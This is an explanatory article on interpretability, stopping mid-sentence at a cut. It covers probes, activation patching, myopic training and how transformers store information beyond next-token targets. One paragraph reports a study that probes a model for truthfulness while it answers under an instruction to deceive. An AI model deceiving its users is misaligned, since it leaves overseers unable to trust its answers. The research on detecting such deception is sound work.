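# Networks that miss their prediction target yet hold the information a task needs

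## What a prediction target measures and what it leaves out

A training program feeds a neural network an input, compares the network's output with the target in the training data, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. People usually evaluate the trained network by making the same comparison on new inputs and reporting the average error or the share of targets that the network matches exactly. For a language model, the targets are the successive words of a text, and the score measures how well the model predicts each word from the words before it.

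Prediction scores measure a network's outputs and leave out whatever else it computes along the way, which can be a lot. A network can miss nearly all of its targets and still solve the task its users care about. It can also give a wrong answer while its internal state contains the right one, in a form that a simple measurement can recover. Researchers have no settled name for this mismatch, but they have reported it in separate lines of work on counting, logic puzzles, written reasoning and toy models. Most of these reports concern the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's large language models.

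### How a transformer produces a prediction

A transformer operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in a sequence occupies one position. At every position the network looks up a vector for the token, its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying networks from within, write the work of layer k as

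h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attentionₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where h stands for the hidden states at all positions together. The attention part computes, for each position, a set of weights over positions, and adds up vectors from those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that acts on each position separately. Both parts add to the existing hidden state and replace nothing, so the state at a position is always the embedding plus the sum of all contributions so far. This running sum is the residual stream. The equations omit a rescaling step that does not matter here.

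The MLP processes each position separately, so within a single pass through the network, information can move between positions only through attention. In a language model, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, a linear map called the output layer turns the hidden state at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

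A hidden state in the middle of the stack feeds the higher layers at its own position, which end in the prediction of the next token. It also feeds attention at later positions, and so influences the predictions made there. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) bases its analysis of training on this division. A position's prediction pathway is the part of the computation there that determines the prediction at that same position. Hidden states can contain a good deal of information that lies outside this pathway. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) had already described a token's vector as having two roles, predicting its own output and preserving what the network needs to build the vectors of other tokens.

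No attention step uses the hidden state that the last layer produces, so only the output layer at the same position can use it. Anything that position 12 supplies to position 40 must come from a lower layer. If the last layer's hidden state contains information that the output layer does not respond to, that information affects no output, even if a researcher can easily measure it.

### The loss

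Most language models train on next-token prediction. At position i the target is the token that actually comes next, xᵢ₊₁, and the cross-entropy loss adds up one term per position:

L = − Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the true next token, given the tokens before it. Papers usually divide the sum by the number of positions and report the result in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A position contributes 0 if the model put all its probability on the true token. It contributes ln 1,000, or 6.91, if the model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of positions at which the model's most probable token is the true one.

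Both measures weight every position equally, whether its token is a comma or the answer to an exam question. Neither directly measures the information in the hidden states.

Each term in the next-token loss is conditioned on the true earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that researchers must distinguish this setup, called teacher forcing, from autoregressive inference, in which each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. A teacher-forced score measures how well the model predicts the next token in text it didn't write.

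A high loss at a position can have two sources, and a standard identity separates them. Let q be the true distribution of the next token in a given context. Then

expected loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy H(q) is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor that knows exactly how the data are generated. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ p) measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true ones, and it is the only part of the loss that training can reduce. In a synthetic task the experimenter knows H(q) and can subtract it from the loss, but for ordinary text nobody knows it exactly. A loss of 2 nats on a word could therefore mean that the model is weak or that several words could plausibly have come next.

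### What a missed target can mean

Three situations combine poor scores with a well-informed network. They are easy to confuse, and they need different evidence.

In one case, the network gives the right final answer but misses other targets from its training. Suppose a model trained on worked arithmetic writes faulty intermediate lines followed by correct totals. Its average score over all tokens is poor. But if the totals are right on many new problems, the information needed for each total must have reached the position where the model produces it. We can infer this without examining the network's internals, but we can't yet tell where the information was or how it travelled.

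In other cases, the network's answer is wrong or missing, but researchers can still recover the right one from its hidden states. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on hidden states to test whether some quantity can be read from them. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave six GPT and Qwen models lists of comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked a yes/no question about the two people at the ends of the line. Half of the correct answers were yes. Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller of the two Qwen models, got 55.6% right over lines of 4 to 1,024 people, not much better than chance. For short lines, a linear probe could read the right answer from the model's hidden states even though the model's replies leaned towards one side. For reworded versions of longer lines, the signal was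 weaker at the layer and position they measured. Jiang and Zhai suggest that this may have contributed to the failure, but they don't claim a complete mechanism. One comparison involving an endpoint is enough to answer the question, so an answer the probe can read need not come from a chain of inferences.

Counting is a second, more mixed example. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters how many items a sequence contained. When the items were mixed with distractors, the models answered correctly between 10% and 48% of the time, and in three of the six a linear readout of the hidden states gave the exact count more often than the model did. When the items were identical and in one long run, each model stopped counting reliably beyond a certain length. Past that length, the readout from the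 earliest layer they probed still rose with the true count, at 0.3 to 0.5 of its slope at shorter lengths in five models and at 0.06 in the sixth. No layer gave the exact count, so the information the networks held but failed to output was only a rough magnitude.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered more than the next-token prediction from residual streams, including parse trees, the truth of statements, and the correct answer when the model had hallucinated a different one. All such findings are only as reliable as the probe, because the model's behaviour gives no evidence that it has the information.

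In the remaining case, the model has not failed. If the next token is drawn at random with equal probabilities, no model can predict it, and a score near zero is the best possible. In the identity above, H(q) is then the whole loss and the divergence is zero. Completely random targets are rare outside synthetic data, but partly random ones are common. In Majority, a toy task from Rofin and colleagues, the targets range from random to fully predictable. Each sequence opens with random tokens, ten in the runs they plot, and continues with draws from whichever tokens occurred most often in the opening. The continuation is fully predictable if one token was the most frequent, but if two tied, even a perfect model has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, at every step. During the random opening, linear probes could read the most frequent token so far from the hidden states, although it does not help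 predict the next token. The probes did this better in normally trained models than in models trained with part of the training signal removed.

### Fifty random tokens and one answer

In this example, one sequence contains both the random targets and the solved task. The vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, numbered 0 to 999. The sequence opens with a marker, followed by fifty tokens drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary. The fifty-first token after the marker is the sum of those fifty modulo 1,000, which is the last three digits of the sum. The model has 51 targets, and the one that matters is the last, which it must predict at the position of the fiftieth random token.

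A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly gets 0.1% accuracy and 6.91 nats on every target, and hence on average. A model that solves the task gets the same 0.1% and 6.91 on the fifty random targets, because there is nothing to learn about them, and 100% and 0 on the last. Its averages are

accuracy = (50 × 0.1% + 100%) / 51 ≈ 2.1%

loss = (50 × 6.91 + 0) / 51 ≈ 6.77 nats

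So solving the task completely lowers the average loss by 0.14 nats, about 2%. A model that solves the task can even have a higher average loss than one that has learned nothing, if it is overconfident elsewhere. Suppose it puts half its probability on one arbitrary token at each random position and spreads the rest evenly. Its expected loss at those positions is 7.59 nats, which brings its average over the sequence to 7.44.

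| Model | Accuracy, all targets | Loss, all targets | Accuracy, answer only | Loss, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned nothing | 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| Solves the task | 2.1% | 6.77 | 100% | 0 |
| Solves the task, overconfident on random tokens | 2.1% | 7.44 | 100% | 0 |

The arithmetic holds for any function whose values are spread evenly over the vocabulary. It doesn't show whether training would find the function, and a sum over fifty terms might well be too hard for an actual network. The advantage of the sum is that it depends on every token, so someone who knows only forty-nine of the fifty has no better than a 0.1% chance of guessing the answer. A model that solves the task must therefore combine information from all fifty positions at the last one, even though the target at forty-nine of them was noise.

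A network could do different amounts of the addition at the earlier positions and still get the same prediction scores. Each of those positions could hold only the identity of its own token, leaving the whole addition to the last position. Or the network could keep a running total as it goes, which would help only with the final prediction.

Teacher forcing makes the model look worse here than the sequences it generates would. If the model generates a sequence by sampling from its own probabilities, it produces fifty random tokens and then their correct sum. An observer would find nothing wrong with that sequence, even though almost none of its tokens match those of any particular test sequence.

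Suppose a network computes the sum correctly and holds it in its hidden state at the last position, but fails to pass it to the output, so it spreads its probability evenly there too. Its scores would be exactly those in the first row of the table. Only examining its hidden states could distinguish it from a network that has learned nothing, because the two would have the same score at every position and the same average.

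### Decodable and causally used

A quantity is decodable if a probe can recover it from the hidden states, whether or not the network uses it. It is causally used if changing it inside the network changes the output in the way its content predicts. The standard test of causal use is activation patching. Researchers run the network on two inputs, replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from the other, and measure how far the output shifts towards that of the other input.

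Information that can be decoded from a transformer is not necessarily used, in part because it can be stored where no later computation reads it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show this in a vision transformer, which processes image patches instead of words. They trained it to count shapes in simple synthetic images until it made no errors. In the last layers, probes on the patches that contained objects recovered the total count with more than 90% accuracy. Replacing those states with states from a paired image left the prediction unchanged, because by then the count had moved to a separate summary token from which the network forms its answer. The study covers only one small model and 20 pairs of images, but the point about the transformer's structure does not depend on the size of the study.

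A hidden state can affect the output even when the part a readout can decode does not. In their counting task, Dai and Fan shifted the hidden state at the prompt's last token along the direction their linear readout used. This changed the readout's count but left the models' answers the same at essentially every site. When they instead replaced the entire last-layer state with the state from another prompt, the models produced the first token of that prompt's answer. In three of the six models, shifting the count at all the item positions together, halfway through the layers, did change the answer, so these models used the count at those positions even though they did not use the readable count at the last token.

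Networks also keep information that no longer helps them predict. The forum post *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* describes a small experiment in which a transformer kept information about a coin in its residual stream long after the coin had stopped affecting the sequence. Deleting that information did not change the model's predictive accuracy. Such a result is weak evidence on its own that the information was unused, because a network may hold a second copy, as Barez and colleagues point out about deletion experiments in general. In this case, the design of the task makes it more likely that the model was not using the information.

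A probe can also draw on a mixture of information that the network uses and information that merely accompanies it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model answered True or False under an instruction to deceive. They used a second network to split the hidden state into thousands of components, called features. Only two features were among both the 16 that the probe weighted most and the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. These figures overstate the difference between the first two groups. When the researchers chose the features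 on one half of the data and tested them on the other, features high on both lists still flipped more answers, but only by 12.2% to 8.5%.

The most basic worry is that the probe, rather than the network, computes the answer. In the fifty-token example, the answer is a function of the input, so any record of the input contains it in principle. An untrained attention step with equal weights on all positions outputs the average of the fifty embeddings. If the embeddings are linearly independent, a linear regression can recover the ordinary sum of the token numbers exactly from that average. A slightly more flexible probe would also reduce the sum modulo 1,000, and so get the answer from an untrained network.

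Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a condition that rules this out. A quantity that a probe can read counts as learned only if no function from the probe's own simple class can recover it directly from the input. The ordinary sum fails this condition because it is a linear function of the raw tokens. The sum modulo 1,000 passes because no linear classifier can recover it from the raw tokens, so finding it in a hidden state with a linear probe would be informative about the network. As a companion check, Barez and colleagues recommend routinely training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

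A failed probe is also poor evidence that the information is absent. In the middle layers of the vision transformer, Huang and Chang could read little about the total count from the patches with objects. But when they replaced the state of the object in a one-object image with that of an object from a two-object image, the prediction rose from 1 to 2. The same thing occasionally happens in language models. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which tested vectors that researchers add to a model's hidden states to steer it towards a task. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors steered the output although three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had all failed to find the answer.

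## Why training stores information that the current prediction does not need

In the fifty-token sum, the next token is noise at every position but the last, so the loss at those positions cannot train a network to keep a running total. A network may still learn to keep one, because the loss at each position also trains the hidden states at earlier positions. Training traces the loss backwards through every connection in the network to work out how the parameters should change, and attention connects each position to the ones before it.

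### The two parts of the gradient

Take the hidden state h at some layer and at position i. Let Lⱼ be the loss at position j, so that the total loss L is the sum of all the Lⱼ. Losses at positions before i do not depend on h, because attention only looks backwards. The gradient of the total loss with respect to h, which gives the direction in which a small change to h raises the loss fastest, therefore has two parts:

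∂L/∂h = ∂Lᵢ/∂h + (∂Lᵢ₊₁/∂h + … + ∂Lₙ/∂h)

The first part comes from position i's own prediction. The part in brackets comes from later predictions, which depend on h through attention. Training moves the parameters against their sum.

Because of the bracketed term, training can store information that position i does not use. Suppose h has a component a that affects the prediction at position i, and a component b that only later attention steps read. Then ∂Lᵢ/∂b is zero, so the bracketed term alone determines how training changes b. If storing something in b lowers a later loss, training will tend to store it. This does not directly worsen the prediction at position i, but a real network has a limited number of dimensions and layers, so using them for b can leave less capacity for a.

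In the fifty-token sum, the next-token loss at each random position pushes probability towards whichever token came next in that sequence. Once the network spreads its probability evenly, these pushes cancel over many sequences. The gradient from the loss on the final answer does not cancel in this way. If the last position already reads from position 49, and predicts slightly better when the hidden state there contains a partial total, this gradient strengthens the partial total.

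That condition may not hold, because a gradient can only strengthen an arrangement that already helps slightly, and half of a calculation may not help at all. Rofin and colleagues note that on some synthetic tasks, including Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star graphs, training seems to leave hidden states with only the information the next token requires.

In the last layer the bracket is always zero, because no later position reads that layer's output.

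### Myopic training

A hidden state can help predict later tokens even if the losses on those tokens did not shape it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names two explanations for hidden states that turn out to be useful later. In pre-caching, the network computes features at position i that are irrelevant to the prediction there, because training also reduces the losses at later positions. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful at later positions.

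To distinguish breadcrumbs from pre-caching, Wu and colleagues introduced myopic training. Later positions still attend to earlier hidden states, but backpropagation treats those states as constants. This removes the bracketed term from the equation above, so a myopic network can still leave breadcrumbs, but training does not reward it for pre-caching. They call the difference in loss between the best myopic network and the best ordinary one the myopia gap. It measures how much pre-caching reduces the loss for a given architecture and kind of data.

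They first built a task on which the gap should be large. At each position n the network receives a random number xₙ, drawn from a normal distribution, and a switch zₙ that is on with probability p. It must output

yₙ = xₙ if the switch is off

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if the switch is on

The value sin(10xₙ) never helps at position n and is useful later only if the switch comes on at one of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can solve the task by computing one sine per position in its first layer and adding up ten of them in its second. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines in advance, the second must compute all ten at once from the raw numbers, which is much harder with the same number of parameters.

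The ordinary networks computed the sines in advance. After the first layer, a linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) from the hidden state at position n, but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, it could read the earlier ones too. The probe can't have computed the sine itself, because the correlation between xₙ and sin(10xₙ) is below 10⁻²⁰, so a linear function of xₙ is useless for predicting it. The last hidden state still contained sin(10xₙ), left over from the first layer, in directions that don't affect the output.

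The comparison with myopic networks suggests that the ordinary networks also used the stored sines. Wu and colleagues trained both kinds at four values of p and divided the loss by p so that the results could be compared. The ordinary networks had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, and the myopic ones between 0.97 and 1.26. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic networks had learned very little of the hard part. Even at p = 0.01, where a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, the ordinary network computed and stored it.

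### Direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing

A transformer can also store apparently useless information because it uses the same parameters at every position, and myopic training does not prevent this. If a feature helps the prediction at position 40, training adjusts the parameters to compute it, and those parameters may also compute it at position 12, where it doesn't help.

Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing and treat it as one of three routes by which a feature can arise in a chosen hidden state h. Direct learning is the training signal that runs from position i's own loss back through h. Pre-caching is the signal that runs from later losses back through h. Circuit sharing covers all of the signal that does not pass through h. To separate them, the researchers trace the loss backwards a second time with h held constant. Writing ∇Lⱼ for the parameter gradient of the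 loss at position j, and ∇Lⱼ* for the same gradient with h held constant, they define

direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = sum over later positions j of (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*)

shared = sum over all positions j of ∇Lⱼ*

The three parts add up to the full gradient by construction, but the decomposition doesn't show which route matters for any particular feature. It also depends on the choice of h, and "shared" covers everything that bypasses h.

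Experiments can remove two of the routes. Myopic training removes pre-caching, and untied training removes circuit sharing across a chosen position m by using separate parameters for the positions before and after m. Under untied training alone, gradients still flow between the two sets of parameters because the second set attends to hidden states that the first produces. When both methods are used, nothing after m can influence the parameters used before it.

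Unlike an untied network, a myopic network may not receive the signal it needs to find the best solution, because some solutions need a first attention layer whose output doesn't help any prediction until a second layer uses it.

Rofin and colleagues tested this on Majority, the toy task in which a continuation repeats the most frequent token of a random opening, and on a harder variant, Conditioned Majority, in which it repeats the token that most often came directly after the token A in the opening. One way to solve the harder variant is for the first attention layer to mark each position with the token before it, and for the second to collect the positions marked A. During the random opening, knowing that the previous token was A does not help predict the next one. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with ten random seeds and measured accuracy on the first token of the continuation.

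| Task | Ordinary | Untied | Myopic | Myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Myopic networks learned Majority, which needs only one attention step, but failed to learn Conditioned Majority. Their 76% accuracy is less impressive given that the vocabulary has three tokens, so guessing would get at least a third right. On both tasks, probes read the relevant feature from the opening least reliably in networks that were both myopic and untied, and changing either property improved the readout.

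Rofin and colleagues also trained each network a second time, with the same random seed and data order, to see which route had produced a feature. At each step they measured how far each of the three gradient parts moved the probe's reading towards its final value. In Majority, most of the movement during the random opening came from circuit sharing, until the tenth token, where the feature first helps the next prediction. In Conditioned Majority, pre-caching produced the mark in the untied networks, as expected, but the ordinary networks showed no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the ordinary networks had learned a less robust shortcut, so 99% accuracy is not evidence that a network uses the two-step method.

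### How much pre-caching happens in language

The first measurements on ordinary text suggested that pre-caching matters little. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a model that could not read earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, even though training had not adjusted its hidden states to lower the loss at later positions.

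The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where it had little earlier text to draw on and could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it fell behind as the passage went on. To estimate how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model gives up to help later predictions, the researchers trained another model that read its past from the frozen ordinary model and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, an improvement of only 0.02 over the ordinary model.

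The gap seems to grow with model size. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap widened with size from 70 million parameters upwards. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because they did not train these models from scratch. They started from finished checkpoints and gave them either ordinary or myopic training on 10 million short passages. The myopic versions therefore began with behavior learned in ordinary training, and part of the gap could reflect how much of it the short extra training disrupted.

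Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in a much smaller model. They trained four-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The myopic models had an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with the idea that pre-caching matters mainly at scale, but the two experiments differ in their data, model, length of training and where the researchers cut the gradient. In Wu and colleagues' version, the loss at a position still trains the matrices that convert earlier hidden states into the vectors that attention uses. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut after those matrices, which would remove that training signal too. This difference may explain some of the larger gap.

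Their probes suggest what the myopic models lacked. Parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as easy to read from myopic models as from ordinary ones, so simple syntax does not seem to need pre-caching. The exception was a token's position in the original story, before the researchers cut out a 64-token passage. In the two middle layers of the ordinary models, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning.

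Retraining a large model takes too much compute, so researchers studied Google's Gemma 2 2B without retraining it. They removed one feature at a time from a hidden state and measured the ratio of the change in later predictions to the change in the immediate one. Across 14,565 features, those connected with code and the formal structure of text were overrepresented at both extremes of this ratio. One feature related to class and method definitions had more than 13,000 times as much effect on later tokens as on the next one, mainly because its effect on the next token was close to zero. The ratio describes the finished model, so it only approximates how training would act on a feature at that point and doesn't show how the feature arose earlier in training.

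The same experiment separates pre-caching from look-ahead, the finding that a probe can often predict tokens several steps ahead from a single hidden state. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The maps relied less on features with a high ratio, which are the most likely to be pre-cached. The researchers consider this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation of look-ahead. At the least, a probe's ability to predict future tokens is poor evidence that the model prepared for them.

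### Planned rhymes at the newline

Rhyme is a clearer case, because the end of one line constrains the end of the next. At the newline between the two lines of a couplet, the model only has to predict the first word of the second line, which is an easy target. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether the hidden state at that newline also contains the rhyme word the model will write, on average eight tokens later. They used fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

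In the largest model of each family, linear probes predicted the rhyme word much better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage was within the margin of error. In general text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

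Only one of the fourteen models, Gemma-3-27B, used the rhyme information that the probes had found at the newline. When Ma and Rui replaced its hidden state there with one from a run whose first line ended on a different rhyme, up to 63% of the second lines switched to that rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The same replacement had almost no effect in the other thirteen models. In nearly all of those, replacing the hidden state at the first line's last word did change the rhyme. These models seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word when it is needed, and the information at the newline is decodable but not causally used.

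In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word changed the second line's rhyme in the early layers but stopped doing so at around layer 30, just as the state at the newline began to affect the rhyme. Ma and Rui traced the transfer between these two positions to five attention heads, which are attention computations that run side by side within a layer. When they altered only what these five heads carried from the last word to the newline, 57% of the second lines switched rhyme, nearly as many as when they replaced the entire state. They cite evidence from Lindsey and colleagues of a similar transfer to the newline in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

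The causal result comes from five pairs of opening lines and one kind of task. A cross-check with a different intervention on more prompts gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family. Neither method shows whether losses at later tokens created the representation at the newline. Attention from the newline to the rhyme word would bring rhyme information there even without those losses, perhaps because it helps predict the next token. Determining how much of it is pre-caching would require a myopically trained model of similar size.

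### Random sequences with a hidden state

In the toy tasks, the experimenters chose a feature and knew where it was useless. A harder case is a sequence in which every token is partly random. To predict it as well as possible, a network may need a detailed representation of the process that generates it.

The standard example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello, in which a program picks every move at random from the legal ones. If ten moves are legal, a perfect model gives each a probability of 10% and matches the actual move only one time in ten. But working out which ten are legal requires the position on the board. The input lists only the squares played, and discs change colour when the opponent encloses them, so the model has to compute the current colours from the history of the game.

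Researchers had found the board in the hidden states of such models, but later work described this "world model" as fragile, especially between boards that allow the same moves. Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation. They call an occupied square useful at a given moment if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. In a six-layer model, probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones, and the difference grew towards the output. They then measured how much each of the three routes had contributed to each kind of square. The 95% intervals, in the units of their influence measure, were these:

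| Route | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning contributed nothing measurable to the model's representation of squares that are useless for the current prediction. The other two routes did contribute, which explains why the model represents these squares at all and why it does so less reliably than the useful ones. A myopic version of the model trained less stably, performed worse and represented the board much less well. The measurements cover one training run and the 16 central squares, and the results varied considerably between stages of the game.

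There is a general reason why predicting a random process requires more than the next token's probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, study sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process is always in one of a few hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens keeps a belief, a list η of probabilities for the hidden states. After a token x the belief becomes

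η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and 1 is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their processes repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Its hidden states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random bit". Applying the update rule gives the following for an observer who starts at an unknown point in the pattern:

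| Tokens seen | Belief (0, 1, random) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |

The best next-token prediction is the same in all three rows. An observer who kept only that prediction could not tell the rows apart, so would predict badly one step later.

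Unlike this observer, a transformer can reread all the earlier tokens at each step, so it doesn't have to carry a belief forward. It still has to compute the belief, or something equivalent, wherever the belief affects the next token. Because it uses the same parameters at every position, it will then tend to compute the belief at other positions too.

Shai and colleagues found such beliefs in trained transformers. One process they tested, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the reachable beliefs form a fractal. A linear regression from the transformer's 64-dimensional last hidden state to the true beliefs reproduced the fractal. The fit improved during training and held on data the regression had not seen. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fractal disappeared. Mess3 is a limited test of whether transformers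 store information beyond what they need to predict the next token, because it has as many tokens as hidden states. The next-token probabilities may therefore already determine the belief, and the transformer's last hidden state must contain those probabilities anyway. For some other processes, the researchers found the belief geometry spread over several layers.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) separates the two kinds of information more cleanly. The sequences are random walks on a grid that must reach a fixed end point after 20 steps. The walker's position and the time are enough to predict the rest of the walk. Predicting only the next step requires at most three numbers, which contain less information than the position and time. Small transformers trained on these walks reached the best possible loss. Right after attention, their hidden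 states contained the walker's position divided by the number of steps taken, and the logarithm of the number of steps. Later layers converted this into probabilities for the next step.

This result suggests a simpler source of surplus information than pre-caching or circuit sharing. A network may compute more than the next token requires because the richer quantity is a convenient stage in making the prediction. Here, the position divided by the number of steps is the average of the steps so far, and averaging over earlier tokens is about the easiest operation for attention. The prediction task alone does not require this stage, since recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state forward, reached the same loss without computing the position separately.

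### Two predictions that failed

All of this counts against the simple rule that a feature is in the residual stream if and only if predicting the next token requires it. An independent researcher tested that rule in 2026 on small transformers, using seven kinds of data, and reported the results in a forum post. For two of the seven, the researcher published numerical predictions before training the models, and both predictions failed.

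In the first test, a model predicted steps along paths through 100,000 small mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the author predicted that the starting cell would fade from the hidden states late in the path. The prediction allowed a probe for the starting cell to be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one, but the actual difference was 0.15. The author then relaxed the rule behind the prediction, because attention can copy early tokens forward whether or not they help, but still expected the network not to hold useless quantities that it would have to compute.

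The second test used web server logs, and one of the relaxed rule's two predictions held. The size of the first request in a session was still readable later, as predicted. But a running count of large responses was also readable, although the rule predicted it would be missing. For the count, the trained network's advantage over an untrained one was 0.29, or 0.22 after the author controlled for position in the session, which rises with the count.

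These results come from one person's work on toy models. For both kinds of data, the author checked only the models' general prediction quality and did not separately test whether they had learned the task. The running count may also be more useful for predicting the next request than the author assumed, because in real logs a session with many large responses probably differs from other sessions in ways that help with that prediction. The work is still useful because it records predictions that could fail. Its results fit the view that a feature's usefulness for predicting the next token affects how well a network represents the feature, but does not determine whether the network represents it at all.

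### Training on the answer alone

A position's own loss and the losses at later positions can both shape its hidden state, and experiments can remove either influence. Answer-only loss removes the position's own loss by scoring the network only on the answer token. ∂Lᵢ/∂h is then zero at all other positions, and only the answer's loss trains their hidden states. Myopic training instead removes the gradient from later losses.

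Another forum post describes such an experiment, in which a network must work out the result of applying a chain of up to six symmetries of a triangle in order. The triangle has six symmetries, three rotations and three reflections. Because the order matters, the network can't get the answer by counting how often each symmetry occurs. It can work step by step with a table of 36 entries, one for each pair of symmetries, or it can memorise the results for whole chains, which takes 46,656 entries at length six. The network can store intermediate results at the operator tokens between the symmetries. The token after each operator is an arbitrary symmetry, so an intermediate result doesn't help predict it.

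In the author's runs, standard transformers never learned the step-by-step method with the usual loss on every position. With answer-only loss they learned part of it, though not with every random seed. Transformers that reuse one layer's parameters at every depth usually learned it. The answer's loss reaches the earlier hidden states in the same way under both losses, so intermediate results could still form under the usual loss, but it must make the step-by-step method harder to find. The author suspects that memorising is easier under the usual loss but didn't investigate why, and thinks that longer training might eventually have produced the step-by-step method.

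The author then trained a standard eight-layer model in two phases, first on the answer alone until it made no errors, and then on every position. A comparison model of the same size trained on every position from the start. Both models learned to answer almost perfectly. To look for intermediate results, the author applied the output layer to the hidden states of every layer at the operator tokens. In the two-phase model, the results of most steps appeared there in order, with later steps mostly in higher layers. In the comparison model, they appeared no more often than chance. When the author set the hidden states to zero at the layers where the intermediate results formed, the two-phase model lost its accuracy but the comparison model did not.

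Every model that had learned the method from the answer alone kept it during the second phase, under the usual loss. Meanwhile, its outputs at the other positions came to match the statistics of the random tokens there.

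## Finding where the information sits by intervening on hidden states

Setting a hidden state to zero removes everything in it, so it can't show which part the network needed. Activation patching is more specific, because it swaps in a real hidden state from a run that differs in only one respect.

### The patching procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network that has learned the fifty-token sum keeps a running total at the earlier positions. The researcher can test this in four steps.

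1. Choose two inputs that differ in one variable. The researcher takes one sequence, the clean input, and changes only its twelfth token to make the corrupted input. The correct answers now differ, say 640 and 215.
2. Run the network on both inputs and save the hidden states from the clean run.
3. Run the network on the corrupted input again, but overwrite the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved clean state. Everything after that point runs as usual.
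4. Measure how far the output moves from the corrupted answer towards the clean one.

The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the output layer's score for the clean answer minus its score for the corrupted answer. The result of the patch is then

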